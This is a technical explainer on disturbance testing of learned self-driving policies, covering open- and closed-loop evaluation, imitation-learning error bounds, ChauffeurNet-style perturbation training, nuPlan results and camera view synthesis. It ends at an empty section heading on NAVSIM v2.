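# Testing learned self-driving policies with trajectory perturbations and loss of control

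## What a disturbance test does to a learned driving policy

A learned driving policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a car observes into a planned path or directly into steering and speed commands. Most come from imitation learning, in which engineers record an expert, human or automated, and train the network to reproduce the expert's driving. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats every recorded moment as a separate prediction problem, with the sensor readings as input and the expert's action as the correct output. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, built a small example in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The network takes in the last five frames from a camera and a laser scanner, the car's speed and acceleration, and the lane ahead, and it outputs throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second. Kieto trained it on about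 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot.

A disturbance test checks what a policy does after something has moved the car off its usual path. For example, the tester places the car half a metre to one side, turns it a few degrees, shifts the camera view, interferes with the steering or takes away tyre grip, and then lets the policy drive. The policy has recovered if the car returns to stable driving on the intended path. A policy can score very well on ordinary driving tests and still fail a disturbance test, mostly because many ordinary tests never let it leave the expert's path.

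### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test compares the policy's output with a recording and never lets the output move the car. In a closed-loop test the policy drives, so each action changes what it observes next. NAVSIM, the main benchmark developers now use to compare such policies, is close to open-loop. The policy makes one 4-second plan from a recorded frame, and a program scores that plan for collisions, leaving the road, progress and so on. In a newer version, the policy also makes a second plan, from views rendered in advance near the human driver's position 4 seconds later. Every state in the test is therefore at or near one that a human driver reached. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that open-loop evaluation cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover.

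Driving models can do much worse in closed loop than on NAVSIM. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 269 turns in three simulators that rebuild real streets from driving logs. Four of the models had a NAVSIM score, and their plans succeeded on 86–95% of the turns in NAVSIM under a strict rule. In closed loop, the same four passed 9–68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

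Some open-loop scores are informative about closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results and found that the plain distance between planned and recorded path had no significant rank correlation with closed-loop score (−0.36 over seven methods), while NAVSIM's composite score correlated at 0.90 over eight. Eight methods is a small sample, and the two rankings still differed in places. The method ranked third on NAVSIM, for example, came fifth in closed loop. Failure to recover also does not explain all of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop scores. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, points out that open-loop scores can penalize a good path for differing from the expert's, and that closed-loop scores depend on the simulator's physics and on the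 controller that turns a plan into steering.

### Covariate shift and the quadratic bound

A recording of expert driving contains the states that the expert's driving produces. When the policy drives, its small errors move the car slightly off the expert's path, where training examples are scarce and its errors tend to be larger. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy's own driving produces is called covariate shift. Gao and colleagues measured its effect in a model named garage. When the model planned from the human driver's recorded positions inside junctions, the point 2 seconds ahead on its plan fell outside a 1 m corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames. When the model drove on from states it had reached by itself, the figure was 12%. More expert data of the same kind may not help much, as Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in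 *ChauffeurNet* with 30 million examples.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast the damage can grow. Their result limits the policy's total cost:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

T is the number of decisions in the drive. J(π) and J(π*) are the expected total costs of the policy and of the expert, where each decision costs between 0 and 1 (for instance, 1 whenever the car is off the road). ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert in a state the expert reached. Until its first mistake, the policy is still in the expert's states, so each of the T decisions has, on average, at most a probability ε of being that first mistake. After that mistake, each remaining decision adds at most 1 to the cost, and at most T decisions remain. The policy's expected cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most T × ε × T, which is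 why T is squared in the bound.

At 20 decisions a second, a minute of driving is 1,200 decisions. If a policy departed from the expert once in 10,000 decisions and its mistakes didn't affect later decisions, it would make an average of 0.12 mistakes in that minute. At the same error rate, the bound allows 144 extra bad decisions, or about 7 seconds of bad driving. Over two minutes it allows 576, four times as many. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives 1,440 for a single minute, which is more than the total number of decisions, so it no longer limits anything. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore gives the limit as the smaller of T and T²ε.

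None of this predicts how a particular policy will drive. The cost does grow that fast in some problems, but the squared growth comes from assuming that the policy never recovers from a mistake, and on a road it often does. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert drives from there on. If the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behaviour cloning alone can achieve linear growth, given a deterministic expert, a suitable training loss and a network able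 to represent the expert exactly. Driving results also vary with the road. In one of the three simulators, four of the models that Gao and colleagues tested passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns of the same length.

The bound, however, counts any difference from the expert as a mistake, and a network that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. Its ε is therefore close to 1, no matter how well it drives. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which small disturbances die out on their own, but a smooth, deterministic imitator still accumulates error exponentially with the length of the task. These constructions are worst cases too. The paper also shows that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem when the expert's demonstrations are spread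 widely enough around the usual path, which is a fairly good argument for including off-path driving in the training data.

One way to get such data is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in which the policy drives, an expert labels the states it visits with the correct action, and the next policy trains on everything collected so far. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that strays falls off. Extra laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were very similar and contained almost no examples of getting back to the middle. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. The method still works on current systems. Gao and colleagues took an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in one simulator, raised this to 51% with further training on recorded drives, and reached 76% with DAgger. Part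 of the result came from the labels on the policy's own states, since training without them lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the simulator.

### The four parts of a test

A disturbance test reaches these off-path states faster because the tester puts the car there instead of waiting for the policy to err. Two measurements describe the car's deviation. Cross-track error is the sideways distance between the car and its reference path, and heading error is the angle between where the car points and the direction of that path. Both depend on the choice of reference. Kieto measures from the lane, while Gao and colleagues measure from the path the human driver took. If that driver cut a corner, a policy that keeps to the middle is given an error even though it is driving correctly.

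Every disturbance test has four parts: a starting state, a disturbance, a time limit, and a rule for success. Kieto proposes a protocol that specifies all four, but it has no results yet. The car starts at a chosen point on a lane. The tester displaces it by 1, 2 or 3 m to either side and turns it by 0, 15 or 30 degrees either way. The policy has 5 seconds to recover. It succeeds if, without a collision, the car comes within 0.5 m of the lane's centre and 5 degrees of its direction and stays there for 1 second.

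The starting state includes the car's position and speed, the shape of the road, and any history the policy takes as input. After a reset, Kieto's software fills the five-frame history with copies of the first frame, so a displaced car would start with a history in which nothing moves. A car that had drifted to the same spot would have a different history.

Where a disturbance happens matters as much as its size. Gao and colleagues released cars 25 m before a junction with offsets of 0.5 m, 3 degrees or 1 m/s, and the policies had removed the errors in heading and speed by 10 m before the junction. When the car was rotated by 4 degrees at the junction entry, three policies failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they otherwise passed. Each policy failed only when the car pointed to one side, and which side depended on the policy. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused 1 failure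 in 176 runs, but that shift is tiny compared with a 4 degree rotation, so the comparison doesn't show that only heading matters.

The limit on recovery can be set in seconds or in metres of road. *LaWanle* scores the car from 20 m before the junction to 5 m past the exit and counts a stall as a failure. A tight limit fails a policy that returns gently, while a loose one may pass a policy that first drifts into the next lane. The rule for success also has to fit the disturbance. Kieto's smallest sideways displacement, 1 m, puts a 1.8 m wide car over the line of a 3.5 m lane, so touching the line could not count as failure. Gao and colleagues let a car cross lane markings and fail it only when part of it leaves the drivable area.

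The tester chooses the displacements, which may not resemble the trouble a policy gets into by itself. After Gao and colleagues trained their policy further on examples of returning to the path after a push, it recovered from 23 of 27 injected deviations. A control policy trained for equally long with no new data recovered from 14. On undisturbed turns, the policy trained on the extra examples did no better than the control in any of the three simulators.

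### A car drifting out of its lane

Take a car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide. In the middle of the lane it has 0.85 m to spare on each side. Now put it 0.5 m off centre, which leaves 0.35 m on the near side, and point it 5 degrees outward at 10 m/s (36 km/h). As long as the car moves where it points, its sideways speed is its speed times the sine of the heading error:

10 m/s × sin 5° ≈ 0.87 m/s

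At that rate, the car covers the 0.35 m in about 0.4 seconds, during which a policy running at 20 decisions a second makes eight. This calculation treats the side of the car as parallel to the line. If a 4.5 m long car is turned about its middle, its front corner reaches the line in under 0.2 seconds.

The correction is mild if the policy makes it immediately. The car must turn at about 6 degrees a second to bring its heading back to zero just as its side reaches the line. This takes a sideways acceleration of about 1.1 m/s², roughly a ninth of gravity. If the policy keeps going straight for 0.3 seconds first, the car is only 9 cm from the line and needs about four times as much acceleration. The six decisions made during that delay would barely change an average error over a whole drive.

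The success rule above can count a car as recovered while it is still on its way out of the lane. A car crossing the lane's centre at just under 5 degrees and 10 m/s takes about 1.15 seconds to pass from 0.5 m on one side to 0.5 m on the other, so it satisfies both limits for more than the required second. Requiring the car to stay within the limits for 3 seconds would rule out this case.

### With grip and without it

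The example so far assumes that the tyres grip, but they can supply sideways acceleration only up to a limit. That limit depends on the friction coefficient, the ratio of the largest force a tyre can exert along the road to the load pressing it down. The immediate correction in the example needs a coefficient of about 0.11. On a surface with a coefficient of 0.1, neither steering nor braking could keep the car inside the line, so testers would learn nothing about the policy from a failed run.

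Disturbance tests fall into two kinds, depending on whether the tyres keep their grip. While they grip, the car goes more or less where its front wheels point, and a given steering angle produces about the same turn as it did in the training data. The policy's difficulty is choosing the right way back from a situation that its training data hardly cover. Tests of this kind displace the car's starting position or shift its camera view.

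When a car loses grip, the usual link between steering and motion fails. The car now has a sideslip angle between the direction it points and the direction it moves, and its sideways speed depends on both sideslip and heading error. A car pointing exactly along its lane has zero heading error, but with 5 degrees of sideslip it drifts sideways at the same 0.87 m/s as before. Turning the wheel further may not make the car turn more sharply, and its yaw rate (how fast it rotates about its vertical axis) may have little to do with the steering angle. Recordings of ordinary driving probably contain very little of this behavior. If a policy outputs a path, a separate controller steers the car, so the car may spin even if the path is right.

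You can't tell from a scenario's name which kind of test it is. Some simulators imitate a loss of control by disturbing the steering and throttle commands of a car whose tyres grip normally. A policy that copes with this can correct a bad command, which is a different skill from catching a slide.

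## Displaced starting positions for planners that work from a map view

The simplest way to disturb a policy is to start the car in the wrong place. If the policy drives from camera images, the tester needs images from the new position, which no camera recorded. Many learned planners avoid this problem because they work from a map view. A separate perception system finds the other road users, and a program draws them as boxes on an overhead map of the road, which is the planner's input. To move the car half a metre to the left, the program redraws the same lanes and boxes from the new position.

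ChauffeurNet, built by Bansal and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo, is a planner that works from a map view. Its input is a set of overhead images, each covering 80 by 80 m at 20 cm per pixel. They show the road, the traffic lights, the speed limits, the intended route, the other road users over the past second and the car's own positions over the past 8 seconds. The car is always at the same pixel, and the view extends 64 m ahead of it. The network outputs ten points, 0.2 seconds apart, for a controller to follow.

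A displaced car needs a correct answer to learn from. Because these planners output a path, that answer is a curve that leads back to where the expert drove. Bansal and colleagues point out that such examples would be hard to make for a network that outputs steering and braking directly.

Only the geometry of the redrawn view is exact. The boxes are still those the perception system found from the original position, and the other cars still move as they did in the recording, even if the displaced car is drifting into their lane.

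### How ChauffeurNet's training examples lead the car back

Waymo's researchers made recovery examples from ordinary recordings. In *Learning to Drive*, a blog post about the project, they explain that they didn't want their drivers to climb kerbs or nearly hit something just to show a network how to recover.

Bansal and colleagues take a recorded stretch of driving with the car's current position at its midpoint. They randomly shift that midpoint by up to 0.5 m on each axis and turn the car by up to 60 degrees to either side. They fit a smooth curve through the original start, the displaced midpoint and the original end. The first half of the curve becomes the car's history, and the second half is the path the network learns to output. The history therefore shows the car drifting to its displaced position, unlike in Kieto's protocol. For half of all training examples, they delete the history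 except the current position, because a network can otherwise learn to continue its past motion and ignore the rest of the view.

Some of the fitted curves are too sharp to drive, so a filter removes those whose curvature exceeds a limit. Bansal and colleagues do not give the limit, and a limit on curvature does not depend on speed. A car that turns through 60 degrees over 20 m of road follows a curve with a radius of about 19 m. Its sideways acceleration, which is its speed squared divided by the radius, is 1.3 m/s² at 5 m/s, as in an ordinary turn, and 5.2 m/s² at 10 m/s, which is more than half of gravity. Some examples that pass the filter may therefore require very hard cornering.

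During training, Bansal and colleagues weighted errors on perturbed examples a tenth as much as errors on real ones, so that the network would not learn a tendency to drive in a perturbed way.

The filter leaves in the curves that hit other cars or run off the road. Bansal and colleagues keep these on purpose and add training losses (quantities that training tries to make small) for exactly these events. For each future moment, the network predicts the probability B that the car's body covers each pixel of the view. The collision loss is

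L = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y)

O is 1 at pixels that another road user covers and 0 elsewhere. The sum runs over all pixels in the view, which is W pixels wide and H pixels high. The on-road loss is the same sum with O set to 1 wherever there is no road. If training used only recorded driving, the collision loss would stop mattering early on, because the expert never crashed and a path close to the expert's has almost no overlap with other road users. The perturbed examples contain collisions, so the loss stays useful throughout training.

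When an example's fitted curve hits a parked car, however, the imitation losses reward the network for following the curve while the collision loss penalizes it. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. The first halves the weight of the imitation losses on every example. The second, imitation dropout, switches them off for a random half of the examples, leaving only the collision loss, the on-road loss and a few related terms.

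### The recovery test

Bansal and colleagues trained five models and tested each in closed loop to see which of these ingredients mattered. In the recovery test, the car approached a bend with 20 variations of starting speed, distance from the lane's centre and heading error.

| Model | Training | Recovered in |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Recorded driving only | None of the 20 runs |
| M1 | As M0, plus perturbed examples | The slower half |
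| M2 | As M1, plus the collision, on-road and related losses | The slower half |
| M3 | As M2, with the imitation losses at half weight | All 20 |
| M4 | As M2, with imitation dropout | All 20 |

The comparison of M0 with M1 is the most informative because the two models differ only in whether they were trained on perturbed examples. M0, trained without them, never recovered, even from the slower starts. All five models, including M0, did well on stop signs, red lights and lane following along straight and curved roads, with 20 scenarios for each situation.

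It is less clear why M3 and M4 also managed the faster starts. Bansal and colleagues believe it is because these two models give more weight, relative to imitation, to the losses for collisions and leaving the road. This fits with M2, which has the same losses but keeps imitation at full strength, and for which they report no advantage over M1. They ran no experiment to check this explanation.

The paper also does not state how large the offsets and heading errors were, how long the policy had to recover, or how close to the lane's centre it had to get. The largest offset could have been 30 cm or 1.5 m. Twenty runs on one kind of road are good evidence that M4 recovers better than M0, but poor evidence of how often M4 would recover in general.

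A model that recovered from displacement could still fail in other situations. M3 recovered in all 20 runs, but it crashed in about half of another 20 runs where a parked car blocked part of the road, as did M0, M1 and M2. M4 crashed in 10% of those runs, and Bansal and colleagues note that even a perfect driver could not have passed all of them, because the car started too fast in some. Behind a slow car, M4 tried too aggressively to pass in two runs and grazed the left edge of the road, while M3 coped better with the largest difference in speed.

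Waymo later used M4 to drive a minivan on its private test track, where it followed a curved lane, stopped at stop signs and made turns. None of these runs started from a displaced position, so the evidence for recovery comes only from simulation.

### The worse driver had the better open-loop score

Bansal and colleagues also ran an open-loop test on 10,000 examples of ordinary recorded driving, measuring the distance between the predicted and recorded paths. M0 had smaller errors than M4, although M4 drove much better in closed loop. M0 did better on this test because it was trained only to bring its output close to the expert's path, which is what the test measures, while the imitation losses were switched off for half of M4's training examples.

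The order of the two models' scores reversed on perturbed examples, where M0 had larger errors than M1 and its predicted paths veered away while M1's led back. An open-loop test can therefore reveal a failure to recover if it includes states from which the car needs to recover. Such a test needs far fewer resources than a closed-loop test, but this version favours M1 because the "correct" paths came from the same curve-fitting method that produced M1's training data.

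Open-loop and closed-loop scores don't always move in opposite directions when developers add perturbation. In two of the nuPlan experiments below, both went up.

### Perturbation in ordinary driving

In *Urban Driver*, Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues (2021) measured how training on perturbed examples affects a policy that isn't perturbed during testing. They trained on 100 hours of driving that Lyft's test fleet recorded in Palo Alto, and one of their baselines was a version of ChauffeurNet's method without the extra losses. The policies then drove 3,600 25-second sequences, each starting from a recorded position. A policy failed if it collided or strayed more than 2 m sideways from the recorded path.

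Plain behaviour cloning strayed that far 1,618 times per 1,000 miles, compared with 82 times for the same network trained with perturbed examples. Failures including collisions fell from 3,091 to 567 per 1,000 miles. The policy's own errors caused all of these deviations, so training on artificial displacements clearly helped with natural ones.

The paper's main proposal, however, is to train in closed loop without perturbation. Scheel and colleagues let the policy drive in a simulator built from the recordings and penalize it for ending up away from the expert's position. They argue that perturbation noise is hard to design well, and their closed-loop policy had only 260 failures per 1,000 miles. Nearly all of its advantage over the policy trained with perturbation is in collisions from behind, of which it had 101 per 1,000 miles against 411. Without these, the closed-loop policy had 158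 failures and the perturbation-trained policy had 154. Collisions from behind are hard to interpret here because the recorded cars cannot brake for a policy that drives more slowly than the human did. Some are still the policy's fault. In one example from the paper, the perturbation-trained policy stopped abruptly after a turn and the car behind ran into it.

Perturbation also made the driving rougher. Instances of excessive sideways acceleration rose from 71 to 1,115 per 1,000 miles, and to 7,285 in a version that also received the car's history. The simulated car could jump to any position and heading from one step to the next, so a policy could recover in ways that no real car could. When Scheel and colleagues added a small penalty for acceleration during training, the policy trained on perturbed examples had more than 10,000 failures per 1,000 miles. Its recovery without the penalty may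 therefore have depended partly on corrections too abrupt for a real car to make.

### What helped and what hurt on nuPlan

Most later work on map-view planners uses nuPlan, a benchmark with about 1,300 hours of recorded driving from four cities. The planner drives for 15 seconds in simulation. It outputs an 8-second path, a controller follows that path using a simple model of the car, and a program scores the drive for collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and similar criteria. The other cars repeat their recorded motion in the non-reactive mode and follow a simple distance-keeping rule in the reactive mode. The benchmark doesn't displace the car at the start, so its results, like those of Scheel and colleagues, concern deviations the planner causes itself.

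*Imitation with Spatial-Temporal Heatmap* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that used ChauffeurNet's idea and took second place in the 2023 nuPlan Challenge. Hu and colleagues moved the car up to 1 m forward and up to 1 m to either side, turned it by up to 14 degrees, and fitted a drivable curve back to the original end point. The overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only slightly, from 0.782 to 0.803, and about two thirds of the gain came from the open-loop part. The non-reactive closed-loop score rose from 0.773 to 0.786, but two of its components fell: staying on the drivable area from 0.985 to 0.951, and progress from 0.985 to 0.922. It is odd that training a car to return to its path made it leave the road more often, and Hu and colleagues do not explain it. In their final planner, an optimizer corrects the path before the car follows it, which raised the drivable-area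 score to 0.994.

*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a planner called PlanTF, makes the most careful comparison. It separates three steps that ChauffeurNet combines: displacing the car, redrawing the scene so that the displaced car is again at the centre of the coordinates and faces forward, and replacing the expert's future path with a computed path back. The table gives non-reactive closed-loop scores, out of 100, for planners that receive different information about the car's own motion.

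| What the planner knows about its car | No perturbation | Displaced only | Displaced and re-centred | With computed path back as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading | 71.86 | 74.28 | 85.99 | 81.35 |
| Also speed and acceleration | 80.67 | 79.85 | 81.76 | 82.10 |
| Also steering angle, with motion data hidden at random in training | 77.28 | 77.70 | 86.48 | 82.95 |
| Past motion | 65.84 | not reported | not reported | 65.14 |

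Displacing the car had very little effect until Cheng and colleagues also re-centred the scene on it. This is probably because the car is always at the centre of the coordinates when the planner drives. Without re-centring, the training examples show a displaced car slightly off-centre and at an angle, so the planner can read the displacement directly from the car's coordinates. That information is missing when it drives. After re-centring, the displacement shows only in the position of the lanes relative to the car, as it would on the road.

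The planner that receives past motion and the one that always receives speed and acceleration gained almost nothing from any combination. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these two planners mostly continue the motion they are given, in which case examples of returning to the path would have little influence on them. Hiding speed, acceleration and steering angle at random during training seems to prevent this. The planner trained that way gained 9 points from perturbation with re-centring, while its open-loop score fell from 88.33 to 87.07.

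The computed path back lowered the scores of the two planners that had gained most. Without it, the planner trains on the expert's original path, which starts slightly to one side of the displaced car. The planner learns to output that path, and the controller steers the car onto it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the controller can easily correct small deviations, and that computed paths may differ from the way the expert drives. But the controller also causes some of the deviations that a planner has to recover from on nuPlan. When the researchers gave it the expert's recorded path on a set of difficult drives, the score was 85.96, compared with 91.61 when the car followed that path perfectly.

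Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result for the computed path in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*. Their Diffusion Planner generates a path by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. During training, they slightly change the car's position, heading, speed and acceleration. They then use a fifth-degree polynomial to connect the changed state to the point the expert reached 2 seconds later. Its six coefficients are just enough to match position, velocity and acceleration at both ends.

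The car in the earlier example starts 0.5 m off centre, travelling at 10 m/s and pointing 5 degrees outward. If the expert kept to the middle of the lane and the car has no sideways acceleration at first, the polynomial path drifts out to about 0.77 m, which keeps the car just inside a 3.5 m lane, and then comes back. The sideways acceleration peaks at about 2.4 m/s², a quarter of gravity, so the planner's target is a recovery that a car can drive.

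The full Diffusion Planner scored 89.19 in the non-reactive mode. It scored 83.78 with displaced cars but no connecting path, and 76.53 with no perturbation. The connecting path raised Diffusion Planner's score by more than 5 points, while PlanTF's computed path lowered its score by 3.5 points on the same set of test drives. The two groups computed their paths differently and used different networks, and Zheng and colleagues do not state how far they moved the car, so it is impossible to tell which difference explains the opposite results. Both groups found that perturbation itself helped substantially, adding about 9 points for PlanTF and nearly 13 for Diffusion Planner.

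Zheng and colleagues report that learned planners are still poor at large sideways movements such as lane changes, which they attribute mostly to training data that consists largely of driving straight ahead. They found that perturbation made their planner somewhat more likely to move sideways but did not solve the problem.

Some planners, including PlanTF's successor PLUTO (2024), alter the scene around the car as well as the car's position. According to *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025), PLUTO trains on altered scenes in which the expert's action is still correct and on others in which it is deliberately wrong, so that the network learns to distinguish them. Some of these alterations remove or insert other vehicles. *AlignDrive* (2026) argues that they mainly improve how the network represents a scene and affect its planning only indirectly. PLUTO outscores PlanTF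 88.89 to 84.27 on the standard nuPlan validation drives in the non-reactive mode, but the two planners differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the altered scenes.

By 2025, displacing the car in training had become routine. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) kept the technique in Flow Planner so that the car could correct itself when badly placed on the road. *LAP* (2025) used Diffusion Planner's version unchanged. *RAP* (2025) extended the technique from map views to camera views. It adds sideways and lengthwise offsets and random noise to the recorded path, then draws simplified camera views from the new positions.

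A planner can also do well on nuPlan without any perturbed examples. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a small network by letting it drive in simulation and rewarding it for staying close to the expert's position and speed. This kind of training needs a simulator, but the policy's own mistakes take the car off the path, so nobody has to decide how far to move it. On the validation drives in reactive mode, DriveMLP scored 86.51, ahead of Flow Planner at 83.31 and Diffusion Planner at 82.80. On another set of drives in non-reactive mode, it scored 86.38, behind Diffusion Planner at 89.19.

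### When training and test use the same disturbance

ChauffeurNet's recovery test displaced the car from its path, and M1 to M4 had trained on examples with the same kind of displacement. The models may therefore have learned only to undo the particular disturbance that the researchers used. Bansal and colleagues do not give the sizes of the test offsets, so readers can't check whether the tests went beyond the 0.5 m and 60 degrees of the training examples.

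The test was at least harder than the training examples. In training, the network makes one prediction from one displaced state, but in the test it has to bring the car all the way back through a series of states that depend on its earlier outputs, the controller and the simulated car. M1 and M2 trained with the same kind of perturbed examples as M3 and M4 and still failed from the faster starts, so such training was not enough to pass.

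The results from undisturbed driving answer the objection better. Scheel and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues did not displace the car during testing, and perturbed training still helped a great deal. The planners had evidently learned something that applied to their own mistakes. But the policy that Gao and colleagues trained to return after a push did no better on undisturbed turns. A developer who wants to claim that practice with artificial displacements improves ordinary driving therefore has to test ordinary driving as well.

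A test can also use a different kind of disturbance from the one used in training. Canevaro and colleagues added random noise to the steering and acceleration commands sent to the simulated car. Diffusion Planner, which had trained with displaced cars, lost more of its score than DriveMLP at every noise level. This suggests that training with displacement only partly protects a planner against other disturbances. But DriveMLP may have been the planner with the familiar disturbance this time, because during training it picks its commands at random from a range around its preferred ones, which is very similar to driving with noisy commands. The two planners also differ in their outputs, since DriveMLP produces commands directly while Diffusion Planner produces a path for a controller to follow.

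A cleaner experiment would keep the planner the same and change only the displacement. For instance, a developer could train with offsets of up to 0.5 m and test at 1 m, or train with sideways offsets and test with heading errors. None of the ablations above does this, although it would be easy in a map view, where the same program can redraw the scene from any position. Kieto's proposed protocol would partly do this for a planner trained like ChauffeurNet, because its sideways displacements of 1 to 3 m all lie outside ChauffeurNet's training range, though its heading errors of up to 30 degrees lie well inside.

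## Displaced viewpoints for policies that drive from cameras

To test a camera-based policy on a displaced car, testers have to make the images that the car's cameras would record. This is much harder than redrawing a map, because near things shift more than far ones. If a camera moves 1 m sideways, a parked car 10 m ahead shifts by almost 6 degrees in the image, a house 50 m ahead by about 1 degree, and the horizon not at all. Testers therefore need the distance to everything in the original image. The new view may also include surfaces that the camera never recorded, such as the far side of the parked car. Turning the camera on the spot is easier, because distance doesn't matter and only a strip at the edge of the image is missing.

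### Side cameras and warped images

The earliest methods avoided estimating distances. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained ALVINN, a small network that steered a van. He shifted and rotated the recorded images to show the road as it would look if the van were off course, and calculated the steering that would bring it back on course.

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) introduced NVIDIA's PilotNet, which used two extra cameras for the same purpose. These cameras, to the left and right of the central one, recorded real images from two displaced positions. For other displacements, NVIDIA's engineers warped the image from the nearest camera. They labeled each displaced image with the steering that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds.

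The warp treats everything below the horizon as flat road and everything above it as infinitely far away. This works for lane markings but distorts anything that stands on the road. Suppose the camera is 1.4 m above the ground. A point 0.7 m up on a car 10 m ahead lies on the same line of sight as a patch of road 20 m ahead, so the warp moves it only half as far as it should. The car's wheels move by the right amount, but the parts above camera height don't move at all, so the car appears to lean.

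NVIDIA also used warped images for testing. Its simulator fed a recorded frame to the network, calculated where the network's steering would take the car, and warped the next frame to match. Whenever the car was more than 1 m from the lane's centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back where the human had driven. The resets kept the warps small, but they also prevented the engineers from testing whether the network could return from further away.

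### View synthesis from recorded drives

VISTA, a simulator from MIT, replaces the flat-road assumption with an estimated distance for every pixel. It places each pixel at that distance in 3D space, then projects the points into a camera at the new position. *VISTA 2.0* (2021) extended the simulator to several kinds of sensor.

*ABNet* (2024) describes how researchers use VISTA to make training data. They place the car at a random position and heading relative to a recorded drive. A model-predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model of the car's motion, then drives the car while VISTA produces the camera images. Each image is labeled with the controller's command, so the training data contain whole recoveries. For *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* (2023), researchers started from only about two hours of real driving, roughly 200,000 images,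 and ran the trained policies on a full-size Lexus.

The policies in *VISTA 2.0* also worked on a real car without further training, and they were more robust than policies trained only on real recordings. In a 2020 project, VISTA's developers had put a real car in near-crash positions and found that a policy trained in the simulator could steer it back. Such a test is valuable because the displaced camera takes real pictures, so a rendering fault can't affect the result.

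Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, used the same kind of view synthesis at comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance system openpilot. They report several faults. Errors in the estimated distances distort the image, and a program has to invent whatever was hidden in the original. Reflections and lighting don't change as they should when the camera moves, especially at night. As with redrawn maps, other drivers don't react to the displaced car. Because the distortions grow with the displacement, it is usually limited to less than 4 m.

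A more worrying problem is that the distortions reveal how far the camera has moved. A network can learn to infer the displacement from them and steer back without using the lane. It would then do well in this simulator but badly on a road. Goff and colleagues saw policies exploit this, so they add noise to the image features during training, which limits the features to about 700 bits of information.

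### comma.ai's lane-centring tests

Goff and colleagues compared three ways of training a policy. The first policy only imitated recordings. The second was trained by driving in synthesized views like those just described. The third was trained by driving in a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's motion.

The two policies that practised needed a correct path to learn from wherever they took the car. Another network supplied it, and that network also receives one second of the recording from a few seconds ahead. This shows where the human driver ended up, so the network can plan a path there from a bad position. Without the later part of the recording, the network showed no tendency to steer back.

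The tests took place in MetaDrive, a simulator with computer-drawn roads. In both the lane-change and lane-centring tests, the car started with a small offset. The lane-centring test took place on a straight or a bend, and the car passed if it settled where a human would drive, which need not be the exact centre.

| Training | Lane centring passed | Lane changes completed | Error of planned path on recordings |
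|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recordings | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Practice in synthesized views | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Practice in a world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy that failed most of the driving tests had the smallest open-loop error, as in the ChauffeurNet experiments. The policy trained in synthesized views recovered every time in MetaDrive, which draws its images directly and so introduces no view-synthesis faults. That policy therefore can't have been relying on those faults alone. But Goff and colleagues state neither the size of the offsets nor a time limit, and two policies passed the test perfectly, so it can't show which of them recovers better.

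World models have a different fault. They can shift the view less than requested. Goff and colleagues commanded a smooth sideways shift of 0.5 m over 25 steps (5 seconds) and used a separate network to measure how far the generated view had moved. Over 1,500 runs, it moved less than 0.5 m on average. A tester who didn't check this would give the policy an easier test than intended.

comma.ai later gave both of the policies that had practised to a group of 500 openpilot users for about two months. The policies steered for 48% and 52% of the distance these users drove. Evidently they are usable on real roads, but nobody displaced the cars, and drivers can switch the system off whenever they like, so these figures don't measure recovery.

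### Scenes rebuilt from driving logs

Newer simulators fit a three-dimensional model to a whole recorded drive. The usual method is Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from many small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. An optimizer adjusts the blobs until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the real ones. The simulator can then render the scene from other positions and move other vehicles separately from the background.

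This process does not guarantee a good image away from the recorded path. Blobs at the wrong distance may still line up when seen from the original camera positions, but from 2 m to the side they can appear as streaks or blurred edges. The appearance of surfaces that no camera saw is also a guess.

### Pseudo-simulation in NAVSIM v2

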